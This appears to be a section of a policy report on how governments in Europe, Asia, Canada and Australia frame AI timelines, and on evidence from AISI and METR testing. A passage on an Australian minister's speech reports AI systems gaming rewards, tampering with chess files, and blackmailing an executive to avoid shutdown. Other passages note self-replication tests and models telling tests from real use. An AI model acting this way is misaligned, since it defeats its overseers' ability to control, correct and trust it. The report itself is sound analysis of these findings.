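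Germany's later goals are about using AI. In July 2025 Chancellor Friedrich Merz's cabinet adopted a technology programme that aims for a tenth of the country's economic output to be based on AI by 2030. "Based on" is hard to define here, so the government could probably say it had met the target under several definitions. The target would be ambitious if AI remained an assistant that companies adopted slowly. If AI could do most of a remote worker's job by 2029, as in Britain's Transformation Economy scenario, 10% might look low.

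Speaking about the pace of AI at the German government's Digital Summit on 2 November 2026, Chancellor Merz described Germany as being in a "storm of technological transformation" (Euronews, *Merz*, 2026). Kerl's *Merz* (2026), on the website of Merz's party, the Christian Democrats, introduces the speech with the line that "we" no longer stand before an epochal change, presumably because the change has begun. These remarks describe the present, so someone could agree with them and expect AGI in 2028, or expect no AGI at all and think existing systems are enough to transform German industry.

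Merz called for Germany and Europe to move faster in the international AI competition, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundesregierung wirbt für Tempo im KI-Wettlauf* (2026). But Tageblatt's *Merz* (2026) reports that, although AI often develops faster than politicians can act, he saw no reason for haste at any price and pointed to the rhythm of human life. He also wanted human values to guide AI.

Germany could reconcile the two by having engineers and companies hurry while schools, courts and employers adapt at a speed people can tolerate. That works if Germany can choose how quickly AI changes daily life. It has some control, through its laws and because companies take time to reorganise. But American companies decide when much more capable models go on sale, and German exporters would have to respond if their foreign competitors used them. A gradual approach is therefore safer on a long timeline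 than on a short one. The chancellor's remarks are not a forecast, but they carry more weight than a minister's would.

### Sweden, Spain and Ireland

Sweden's government appointed an AI commission in December 2023 and gave it until July 2025. The commission considered the situation urgent because of what other countries were doing, and it delivered its proposals in November 2024, more than seven months early. It warned that Sweden was losing ground to comparable countries and proposed a five-year spending programme.

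In 2025 the Spanish prime minister's foresight office published *HispanIA 2040*, which describes how AI could improve life in Spain over the following 15 years. It is partly a scenario and partly a statement of what the government would like to happen. Foresight offices usually choose a horizon far enough away to allow large changes, so the choice of 2040 is weak evidence of when Spanish officials expect AGI.

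Ireland influenced the European debate in 2026 because it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, for the second half of the year. In October it hosted an International AI Summit in Dublin for more than a thousand guests. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment chose the theme "Enabling AI to Power European Growth". A host chooses a theme that most guests can accept, so the theme is better evidence of what European governments and companies wanted to discuss than of Irish expectations.

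### The Dublin summit

A month later, on 13 November, the heads of the 27 governments met in the same city. António Costa, who chairs their meetings as president of the European Council, had asked them to discuss AI because of the "rapid pace" of its development. The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026) quotes his invitation, which also mentions AI's "transformative impact on our economies and societies". Neither phrase includes a year, and the leaders could agree that AI is already moving fast while disagreeing about where it will be in 2030.

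The leaders heard from two guests with very different concerns, Arthur Mensch and Geoffrey Hinton. Mensch runs Mistral, the French company that many governments regard as Europe's best hope of a home-grown alternative to American models. Hinton warned that humanity could be "toast" if people cannot control AI (Burne, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’*). In May 2023 he had predicted, without much confidence, that AI would surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. The early end falls about four months after the start of the EU's next long-term budget.

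Costa said after the meeting that Europe needed to adopt AI faster, reduce its critical dependencies and attract more public and private investment. *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that he stressed supervision and international cooperation. The report mentions no date for AGI or any other advanced AI. The Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU's *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government* says the format is for open discussion and strategic reflection, so Costa's summary indicates common ground but does not bind the governments.

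The leaders disagreed more about money. Von der Leyen told them that the EU was planning seven AI gigafactories, with around €30 billion in investment, and that its wider technological ambitions would need at least €500 billion. The National reports that the five American companies investing most in AI were expected to spend $450 billion on it in 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* that the gigafactories had not properly started because member states were fighting over how much of the 2028–2034 budget should go to competitiveness. Macron wanted larger investments and faster decisions. The meeting produced no new binding commitments, and Costa said the leaders would return to AI in February 2027.

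The delay over gigafactories is weak evidence about anyone's AI timeline. Leaders who expected AGI in 2028 would be unlikely to let a plan for computing centres wait for a budget that starts that January, but the EU is slow even when nobody doubts the urgency. At the same meeting, the leaders left Ukraine's financing needs for a later summit, in the middle of a war. The delay is stronger evidence of how hard it is for 27 governments to agree on who pays.

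Some doubts about the plan concerned location and chip supply rather than speed. A study by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, found that many of the planned AI facilities were outside established research centres, and warned that buying the chips abroad could replace one dependency with another (cited in Zhao, Zhang and Gao, 2026, *Dublin summits advance Europe's role in Ukraine talks, expose AI challenges*). A government that wanted results by 2028 would have particular reason to worry about the locations, since a research community takes years to build.

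A smaller group of governments moved more quickly. On 2 December, Macron and Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, brought European technology leaders together in Paris. The same day, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Finland, Italy, Luxembourg and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the Commission. The French president's office says in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) that the initiative will combine public computing power with private investment to create a research laboratory. The plan resembles the European frontier lab that Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations proposed a year earlier.

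A new laboratory makes most sense if the race will last for years or if AGI requires new ideas. If new ideas are needed, the American companies' lead in computing power would matter less, and a well-funded group of European researchers might find them first. If existing methods lead to AGI by 2028, the laboratory will probably be too late to compete.

### The case for acting without a date

These governments agree that AI is already changing the economy and that Europe must build and use more of it soon, whatever the date of AGI. The best argument for this is that dependence on American AI can do harm before AGI arrives. Between 70% and 80% of Europeans use American AI models, according to The National. A hospital that relies on one of them would be in trouble if Washington cut off access, even if the model was far from matching a doctor. European computing power and a usable European model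 would reduce that danger in 2027 as well as in 2040.

Governments gain little by predicting the year when machines will match human reasoning. Scientists asked European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to retract her prediction. The EU's 27 leaders can agree to build data centres more easily than they can agree on a date, and most of their countries would need years to prepare on any timeline.

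This is a strong case for doing something, but it doesn't establish what governments should do first. If a gigafactory opens in 2030, its building and grid connection could last for decades, but its chips may be out of date in about five years. If AGI arrives in 2028, the centre will have opened too late, and the money might have been better spent on guaranteed access to foreign models or on defences against cyberattacks. If AGI arrives in 2040, the operator will have replaced the chips about twice by then. A government that doesn't know the date should therefore secure sites and electricity early and buy the chips in stages. It can reach that conclusion only by considering several possible dates, which talk of a race discourages.

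The shared position also doesn't settle how to reconcile investment with safety. In September von der Leyen had supported a slowdown in self-improving models, and in Dublin the leaders wanted both faster development in Europe and better supervision. These goals are compatible while European developers are well behind, because they can improve their models a lot without advancing the world's most capable AI. If a European laboratory reaches the frontier, its sponsors will have to decide whether they want it to slow down too.

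## Governments in Asia, the Gulf, Canada and Australia

In September 2026, South Korea's deputy prime minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, ruled out a slowdown in self-improving models for his own country, the same month that Ursula von der Leyen called for one. He did not dispute that AI was advancing fast, and he concluded that a country behind the leaders had to hurry.

Bae gave no year for AGI. Neither did Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, in a speech on AI that July, or Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, when asked about the danger AI poses to humanity. Japan's government has set a target of 2050 for robots that learn and act by themselves. The governments of India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have concentrated on how people and officials should use the AI that companies already sell.

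### South Korea and Japan

Bae, who is also science minister, wrote on social media on 16 September that a leading country could adjust its speed, but that slowing down was an entirely different matter for a country that was still catching up and had new markets to create (박, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”* ["Deputy Prime Minister Bae: 'no' to AI speed control"]). He wanted to speed up research and industry boldly, with working safeguards against the risks, some of which he thought hard to predict. 凤凰网's *韩国副总理：不能放缓AI发展 将尽全力推进AI技术* (2026), a Chinese report on the same post, quotes his promise that South Korea would move faster but also more safely.

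Bae's post comes closest to a timeline when it discusses models that approach human intelligence. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Güney Kore Bilim Bakanı Bae*, he argued that the gap between countries that can develop such models and countries that can't may spread over time from technology to industrial competitiveness and national security. Von der Leyen also spoke of AI approaching human reasoning, but she named a year. Bae's argument doesn't need a date, because a gap that widens every year is a reason to start now whether the leaders reach AGI in 2028 or in 2040.

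The newspaper article that reports Bae's post, not Bae himself, describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a model that people mention as the first example of AGI. The description appears between two of his remarks, so it could easily be misread as an official South Korean declaration that AGI is here. Experts at an event that the science ministry held in Seoul in August urged the country to prepare its labour market, hospitals and schools for an approaching AGI era, as 한 (2026) reports in *AGI 시대 성큼…전문가들 "데이터·제도·사회 전환 함께 준비해야"* ("The AGI era draws near"). Hosting the event suggests that the ministry is interested in the subject, but it does not mean that the ministry shares the experts' expectations.

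South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, told the National Assembly in his November 2025 budget speech that in the age of AI, a country that is one day late falls a generation behind. Nobody could plan around that deadline literally, but this urgency about competition helps explain why Lee chairs the country's AI strategy committee himself and why the government wants South Korea to be one of the world's top three AI powers.

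South Korea also has a more exact target. In June 2025 the government started a project to build a national foundation model, a large general-purpose model that companies can adapt to many uses. Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, reports that the project aims for at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading frontier models. This target rises as those models improve, so a team could make a lot of progress and still miss it. If the best foreign model scores 80% on a test, a South Korean model needs 76%, and if the best foreign score rises to 96% a year later, the South Korean model needs just over 91%.

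The target also becomes less demanding as the leaders approach a perfect score. A model scoring 95% would pass against a leader scoring 99%, though it would get five times as many questions wrong. The target does not depend on a date for AGI. South Korea would have to come close to matching AGI if an American company built it in 2029, but the government could still meet the target in full if nobody ever built it.

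Nam reports that by September 2026 the government was reviewing whether to hold the final round of the project's contest between teams and was considering a separate project for a frontier model. Bae said the country should pursue both. *Korea has no plans to follow US push to replace term AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that on 6 October he told the National Assembly that American ambitions were several times greater than South Korea's initial targets, and that this was one reason for the new project. He did not cite any new estimate of when AI would match people.

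At the same hearing Bae used the term "super intelligence" when describing American policy. The term could mislead anyone searching for official views on superintelligence, because on 29 September Donald Trump had ordered American federal agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence". Under that order an ordinary chatbot on a federal website counts as super intelligence, so an American official who uses the term does not necessarily believe that AI exceeds the best experts at anything. Bae's ministry said on the day of the hearing that it had not considered adopting the term.

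Japan's government aims to create, by 2050, AI robots that learn by themselves, adapt to their surroundings and act alongside people, with physical abilities at least equal to a person's. This is the third of the "moonshot" research goals that the prime minister's council on science and technology adopted in January 2020. The interim targets for 2030 include robots that at least 90% of people feel comfortable with in certain situations.

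Nearly all of Japan's moonshot goals, on subjects from food to quantum computing, have a 2050 deadline, so the year comes from the design of the programme and probably doesn't reflect when officials expect AGI. The AI goal also requires a robot body. A system could match people at all mental work and still be unable to carry a patient downstairs, so Japan could develop AGI, or buy it from abroad, well before it met the goal. The target shows only that in 2020 officials thought 30 years of research had a reasonable chance of success.

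Japan's newer policy is mainly about use. In December 2025 the cabinet adopted its first AI Basic Plan, under a law passed that May, and said it wanted Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. It hopes that 80% of the public will eventually use the technology. A government could have these goals under almost any timeline it expected. The targets for robots and users are compatible, but they do little to help a Japanese official estimate how much office work AI will be able to do in 2032.

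### The case for AGI as a national research goal

Few governments without a leading AI company have planned AI spending on the scale of South Korea's. Early in 2025 its science ministry proposed spending about 1 trillion won (then roughly $700 million) on the core technology for AGI. In September 2026 the ministry planned to invest another 4.7 trillion won ($3.49 billion) in a homegrown model, according to Yonhap's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026).

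Bae's reason is that the ability to build near-human AI will determine who prospers in other industries. South Korea's economy depends on exporting cars, ships, chips and electronics. If AI comes to design these better than engineers can, a country that has to rent the AI may lose its advantage in all of them, and the AI's owner can set the price or refuse access. A country with its own model could fall back on it, even if it was somewhat worse.

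Bae also argues that a slowdown makes the world safer mainly if the companies with the most capable models take part, since they will be the first to meet any new danger. A follower that slows down gives up income and bargaining power and does little to delay the first dangerous system. This argument holds as long as the follower remains well behind. It weakens if the leaders agree to slow down, because the followers could then catch up, and the leaders would worry about that before agreeing.

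South Korea can also affect the pace of AI development because two of its companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need. This gives its government influence over everyone's supply of those chips, although using that influence would do South Korea serious harm.

A national goal of building AGI has advantages even if the country never reaches it. Like the frontier lab that Max Reddel proposed for Europe, the attempt would give ministers first-hand knowledge of AI. It would also train engineers and give them a reason to stay. An aim as broad as AGI may suit public research better than a list of products, because companies will pay to develop products anyway.

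The most serious objection is the cost. Even if South Korea spent the whole 4.7 trillion won in a single year, it would come to less than 1% of what the five largest American investors in AI were expected to spend in 2026. That is far too little unless AGI depends more on a new idea than on computing power. South Korea's own planners have hedged by aiming for 95% of someone else's performance, a goal they could meet by imitating well. Doing so would be cheaper than trying to get to AGI first and would provide most of the security that Bae wants.

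There is also no agreed test for AGI, so researchers funded by a ministry will be tempted to choose an easy one. Japan avoided some of this problem by describing what its robots should be able to do, but one interim target depends on how comfortable people feel, which is a poor measure of intelligence.

### Canada and Australia

Canada's government has had to respond to someone else's timeline. When researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in early September 2026, warning of a catastrophe by the end of the decade, AI minister Evan Solomon replied that solutions existed, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (2026). A week later, at a conference in Montreal, Solomon was asked whether he believed that AI posed an existential risk. He did not answer directly, saying "We take all the risks seriously," according to The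 Canadian Press' *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026).

Solomon added that such warnings weren't new, and that Canada had already done a lot "as these models move towards the frontier". He neither accepted nor rejected Coxon's end-of-decade timeline. Ministers often respond this way. Accepting the timeline would have called for a much bigger response than Canada was making, while rejecting it would have meant contradicting Yoshua Bengio, the country's best-known AI researcher, whose work Solomon was about to fund.

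Canada's funding decisions are better evidence of its views on timing than Solomon's answer was. Its AI Safety Institute received C$50 million in the national AI strategy. On the day he avoided the question, Solomon announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to C$300 million in LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded to develop safe AI. LawZero is working on Scientist AI, a new kind of system that would try to understand the world and make predictions without pursuing its own goals. It could check what other companies' agents were about to do and block dangerous actions.

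Scientist AI is a new kind of AI, so it will take years to develop, and it has to be good enough to judge the agents it checks. If AI began to improve itself in 2028, Scientist AI would probably arrive too late. Canada's investment therefore makes most sense if the danger is at least several years away, or if officials think even a modest chance of finishing in time is worth the money. The second reason may well be enough, because two rich countries are sharing the C$300 million cost.

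Canada is also looking for partners. Mark Carney, the prime minister, raised AI safety with other leaders, and on 22 September Solomon said he had talked to his counterparts about setting up an AI safety organisation (The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026)). The same day, Canada and 19 other countries called at the United Nations for stronger oversight of AI, while the United States rejected any push to regulate it, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

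International bodies are usually slow to start. US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in December 1953, and it came into being in July 1957. An AI body that took as long would open in the spring of 2030, near the end of Coxon's decade. A network of existing safety institutes could begin work within months, but it would have less authority.

In other statements, Solomon has concentrated on existing AI. In a July interview with Nichols (2026), *Minister Evan Solomon on why Ottawa wants Canadians to adopt AI*, he explained why he considers AI a foundational technology and wants Canadians to use it. He discussed the frontier again in November, when *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’* (Jäger, 2026) quoted him as giving priority to "the safety of our kids, ourselves, our privacy, and our data". Children and personal data need protection from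 today's chatbots too, so the list does not show how soon he expects more dangerous systems.

In 2024, Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight office, published a list of 35 possible disruptions after asking several hundred people how likely each was, how much damage it would do and how soon it could occur. "Artificial intelligence runs wild" was among the ten that scored highest for likelihood and damage combined. This is closer to a forecast than anything Solomon has said, but the category covers any situation in which AI develops too fast for society to control it, so its estimated timing can't be read as a date for AGI. The office also states that its work doesn't necessarily represent the government's views.

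Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, gave Australia's most detailed warning in a speech to a safety conference in Sydney on 7 July 2026. The speech, *AI Safety Forum*, divided the government's work into two "horizons". The near horizon covers harms that existing regulators understand, such as an unsafe medical device or an automated welfare decision that nobody can explain. The far horizon covers risks from frontier models, including help with biological weapons and, above all, systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

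Charlton did not say how far off the second horizon was, but his examples came from tests researchers had already run. In 2016 OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle a lagoon collecting points without finishing the race. In 2025 a leading model that was losing at chess altered the files that stored the positions of the pieces. In another test that year, a model managing a fictional company's email discovered that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down, and it blackmailed the executive in 96% of trials.

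Charlton stressed that the last test was an artificial simulation. The three cases show that more capable models still have an old problem, which is that they can do what their designers rewarded instead of what the designers wanted. The cases are good evidence that this problem won't disappear by itself, but a model can cheat at chess without being anywhere near AGI, so they don't show how soon a model will be capable enough for the problem to cause a disaster.

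Charlton then said that the chance to get ahead of the technology was open now, but "It will not stay open forever." He gave no date for when it would close, but warned that by the time the evidence of frontier risks was undeniable, it might be too late. British officials made the same argument to Andy Burnham almost five months later, and both versions are equally hard to test. Australia's did have a practical result. The Australian AI Safety Institute began testing frontier models in its first month and signed agreements to share methods and expertise with its British and Canadian counterparts. The institute doesn't have to wait for a forecast, because tests can reveal dangerous abilities on any timeline.

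Charlton has also compared AI to much slower technologies. His speech *The macroeconomics of AI* groups it with steam, electricity and the internet, and in Sydney he again likened it to electricity. But he also told the Sydney audience that AI was unique because it extends human decision-making as well as human strength. If AI follows the pattern of those earlier technologies, Australia has decades to adapt. But the history of electricity may be a poor guide to the timeline if AI can take over decisions, including decisions about how to build better AI.

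### India, Singapore and the Emirates

India's government has come close to saying that it has plenty of time to prepare. Its chief economic adviser writes an annual Economic Survey, which the finance minister presents to parliament. In the January 2025 survey, he discussed AI companies' promise to automate most economically valuable work. He thought that unreliable systems and a lack of infrastructure would slow AI's spread, and that because AI was still in its infancy, India had time to strengthen its institutions and retrain its workers.

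This is a vague forecast, and it is more about adoption than capability. A model could match people at most mental work in 2028 and still take much longer to reach an accountant in a small Indian town. The reasoning is less reassuring for the large Indian companies that write software and answer calls for foreign clients, because those clients can replace a remote supplier with AI without waiting for India's infrastructure to improve.

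In the next survey, in January 2026, the adviser recommended a "bottom-up" strategy of small models for particular tasks, since India is short of capital and advanced chips. He also gave rough probabilities to scenarios, which the British Government Office for Science had declined to do. His three scenarios were for the world economy in 2026. He gave a 10% to 20% chance to the worst, a crisis in which financial, technological and geopolitical shocks reinforced each other, and thought that investments in AI infrastructure made with heavy borrowing could contribute to it. So an official adviser can publish rough odds without embarrassing the government, although these odds concern a financial crash and don't cover what AI will be able to do.

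India's information technology ministry took a similar approach to regulation in its AI governance guidelines of November 2025. It saw no need yet for a separate AI law and preferred to use existing laws and fill gaps as they appeared. One of the guidelines' seven principles is to put innovation before restraint. This approach is reasonable if problems appear gradually enough for officials to notice them, but more dangerous if problems appear too quickly for that.

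Singapore's ministers have been more concerned with AI agents. In January 2026 Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, launched guidance for organisations that let agents act on their behalf. It recommends limiting what an agent can reach and deciding in advance which actions need a person's approval. Companies could already buy such agents, so Teo did not have to predict when they would arrive. The guidance would also be useful for more capable agents, as long as the person approving an action still understands it.

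The following month Lawrence Wong, the prime minister, announced in his budget speech that he would chair a new National AI Council. It oversees national "missions" to use AI in advanced manufacturing, connectivity, finance and health care. A prime minister's time is scarce, so Wong's decision to chair the council is good evidence that he considers AI important, but it is weak evidence of his views on AGI. Singapore has a small, ageing workforce and would want AI to raise productivity in its port and hospitals even if the technology never improved much beyond its 2026 level.

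The United Arab Emirates has set the most aggressive targets for using AI in government. It appointed the world's first minister for AI in 2017. In January 2025 Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, said it wanted to have the first government built entirely around AI by 2027. In April 2026 the country's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that AI agents should run half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations within two years.

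That sets a deadline of spring 2028 for the civil service. Officials who set such a target must believe that agents will be reliable enough by then to renew licences and process applications without constant supervision. This is a fairly modest forecast, since much of the work follows fixed rules. The target is also easy to meet on paper, because an office can describe ordinary software as an agent, or count a service as automated when staff still correct its mistakes. Even if the government met the target in full, that would be weak evidence that AI could do the less routine half of its work.

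### The case for planning around use

Albanese has made the fullest argument for this approach. On 15 July 2026 the prime minister told an audience at the University of Sydney that the question was no longer "if" or "when" AI would transform the economy, but how. The speech, *AI in Australia's interests*, did not mention AGI. He announced an Office of AI in his department and mandatory national standards, which he hoped to bring to parliament early in 2027.

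Albanese said that no government could turn back the clock or press pause, and Australia can't stop American companies from improving their models. But he argued that it can set conditions before companies build there, because AI needs land, electricity and computing power, and Australia has plenty of land and sunlight. He thought that it had to do this at once, because a government can't easily reopen negotiations after "companies have built whatever they want, wherever they want".

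The rules he proposed for data centres show how this can work without a forecast, because debating the date of AGI would have delayed the rules without changing them. Operators would have to pay the full cost of their share of grid connections and put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out. This would protect households from higher bills if AGI arrived in 2028 and companies rushed to build, and any solar farms built to supply that energy would go on powering homes if AGI never arrived and the data centres closed.

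Albanese also drew a lesson from social media, which his government had banned for children under 16. He asked his audience to imagine what would have been different if the world had acted ten years earlier. Governments could see early on how people were using the platforms and what harm resulted, so they could have acted without a forecast, but they did too little. Watching how people use AI might therefore guide policy better than predicting what it will become.

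There is also a democratic argument. Albanese said that nobody needs to be an expert in AI to have a say in it, because the real issues are economic, legal, social and moral. Only a few thousand specialists can debate whether AGI will come in 2029 or 2045, but most voters can have a view on whether a company should pay a songwriter whose work trained its model, and on where it should build a data centre. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that for many countries outside the United States and China, getting a fair share of AI's benefits is more pressing than limiting its risks.

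This argument is persuasive for rules about things officials can already see, but much weaker for jobs. Albanese cited new research by his employment department that found some roles were changing, but graduate employment was high and the number of software jobs was growing. Those figures reflect the effects of the AI that employers had in early 2026. They would have looked much the same whether AI was going to match a remote worker in 2029 or in 2050, so a government that watched only such figures would learn about a sudden change after it had begun.

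Albanese recalls that as a young bank clerk he had to persuade customers to use the new cash machines, with a target of 20%. People expected a job at the bank to last 30 years, and nobody there imagined that most Australians would do their banking on a phone. But the change took decades, long enough for many clerks to retire or find other work. Planning around use served Australia well in that case because use changed slowly, so whether it will work for AI depends on the timeline.

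Asking how AI should be used can't entirely replace asking when it will reach a given capability, because a minister deciding how AI should support good jobs needs some idea of which jobs it will be able to do by the time today's students graduate. Planning around use also leaves out what happens inside AI companies before they sell anything, which is where self-improvement would begin. Australia has partly made up for this with its safety institute, whose staff examine frontier models for risks that have not yet appeared in ordinary use. In effect, Albanese's government bases its economic planning on how AI is used and its safety planning on what AI can do, and has given neither plan a date.

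In his *Speech to AFR AI Summit*, Charlton also described Australia's choice as building an AI industry or renting one. This sounds more like South Korea's position, though Australia wants foreign companies to do much of the building.

| Country | Dated statement | Kind | Capability referred to |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Bae to the National Assembly, 6 October 2026 | Competitive argument for a state project; no year for AGI | A homegrown frontier model |
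| Japan | Moonshot Goal 3, January 2020 | Target for 2050 | Robots that learn and act by themselves |
| Japan | AI Basic Plan, December 2025 | Target for use | AI that most of the public uses |
| India | Economic Survey, January 2026 | Official advice, with odds for an economic crisis | Small models for particular tasks |
| Singapore | Wong's budget speech, February 2026 | Plan for use | AI in four sectors of the economy |
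| United Arab Emirates | Sheikh Mohammed, April 2026 | Target for spring 2028 | Agents that run half of federal government work |
| Canada | Solomon, November 2026 | Warning; no year | Frontier models |
| Australia | Albanese, 15 July 2026 | Plan for use; no year | AI that transforms the economy |

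## Where governments get their evidence

The European Commission supported von der Leyen's 2026 date with remarks by chief executives, while Burnham relied mainly on a letter from a state testing institute. Governments often disagree about AI timelines because they believe different sources. Company staff see new models months before anyone else, but they profit if people think AI is advancing quickly. Most people without that financial interest have older or less detailed information.

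| Source | What it can observe | What it can't observe | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company statements | Unreleased models, internal experiments, how much research AI does | Rivals' unreleased work | Investment and sales, but also avoiding regulation |
| State testing institutes | Models that developers release or submit | Most models that a company keeps to itself | Keeping access to models; larger budgets when ministers worry |
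| Outside evaluators | Internal data, if a company agrees | Whatever the company withholds | Future access and reputation |
| Academic surveys | The range of opinion among researchers | Models that the respondents haven't seen | Less money at stake, though researchers gain from interest in their field |
| International panels | Published research from many countries | Unpublished results, and anything after the drafting ends | Wording that many reviewers can accept |

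### How AISI tests models

AISI tested more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises the results for models released between 2022 and October 2025. The institute still featured the report on its home page in autumn 2026.

In the simplest tests, software marks the model's answers. In others, the model works as an agent, for instance by trying to break into a simulated computer network. For some biology tests, the model writes instructions for a laboratory procedure and other AI models grade them out of ten. Scientists tried some of the instructions in a real laboratory to check that the grades were meaningful. AISI also studies how much AI helps non-experts. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions for recovering a virus as those with only the internet.

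To measure how well models work without help, AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then usually gives the model ten attempts. In late 2023 the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time at software tasks that take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 they succeeded more than 40% of the time. In cybersecurity, the length of task that a model could complete half the time rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025. That length doubled about every eight months, or faster.

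Biologists with doctorates averaged 38% on AISI's open-ended biology questions. Models passed that score in 2024 and later beat it by up to 60%, which implies a score of about 61%. On simplified tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers, success rates rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though AISI had no evidence that models had tried this spontaneously.

These figures were more than a year old by December 2026, and models had improved a great deal since. In a newer comparison, AISI found that the leading open models, which anyone can download, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A government with no special access to the companies can test open models itself, without asking anyone, and learn roughly what the best released models could do half a year before, at least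 on cyber skills.

### From test scores to a date

AISI thought it plausible that the trend would lead to something widely recognised as AGI in the coming years, but warned that its results "should not be read as a forecast".

Suppose an official wants to know when AI will be able to do a month of expert cyber work, or about 160 hours. Starting from one hour in mid-2025, that takes a little over seven doublings. AI would reach that point in spring 2030 if each doubling takes eight months, or at the end of 2027 if each takes four. Tests of existing models can show how fast the trend has been, but not whether it will speed up or be slowed by a shortage of computing power.

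The official would also have a date for the wrong event, because a system that completes half of its month-long cyber tasks is not AGI and may be much worse at work whose results are hard to check. AGI has no agreed test, so the official could not mark the level on the graph at which a system would count as AGI.

AISI acknowledges that its testing may generally underestimate what models can do, partly because developers can get more out of a model by adding software that lets it use tools or break a task into steps. In late 2024, such software raised the average success rate on one set of programming problems by almost 40%. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in the second International AI Safety Report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability.

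Testers also run out of tasks that are hard enough. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Longer tasks are expensive to prepare, because timing people on a month-long project may mean paying several experts for a month. Measurements may therefore be least precise when governments most want a date.

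### Access by permission

AISI needs developers' permission to test models before release. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and gave access only to approved organisations. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the Financial Times reported that the company had declined to submit the model to AISI beforehand, although similar American organisations had access. Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described British fears that only the US government would get to review frontier AI.

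The decision may not have been entirely Anthropic's. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official who said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that AISI tested OpenAI's Astra in the same week that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, which is hard to reconcile with the official's account. Either the policy was newer than the official implied or OpenAI had not followed it.

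The White House reversed its request in October, after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Narayan was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models, but told Bloomberg that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). AISI is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, yet it went several weeks without access to one of the most capable. Canada's and Australia's institutes are smaller and presumably have less bargaining power.

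The dependence could also lead AISI to soften its criticism of companies' models, because it needs their goodwill. It has still published embarrassing findings, including vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it had tested.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The Californian non-profit METR has seen far more of one company than AISI's published tests cover, but even METR usually depends on what developers tell it. For its pre-release assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR could also run a few tests of its own over ten working days. Anthropic could then review and edit the summary.

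A much deeper investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

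METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the public part of the case is based on an index that combines benchmark scores. Anthropic's models had risen on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

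When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell from two to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been underestimated, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. A government interested in the whole industry should hesitate to apply the figure of two to every company.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers at Anthropic saw signs that it soon might.

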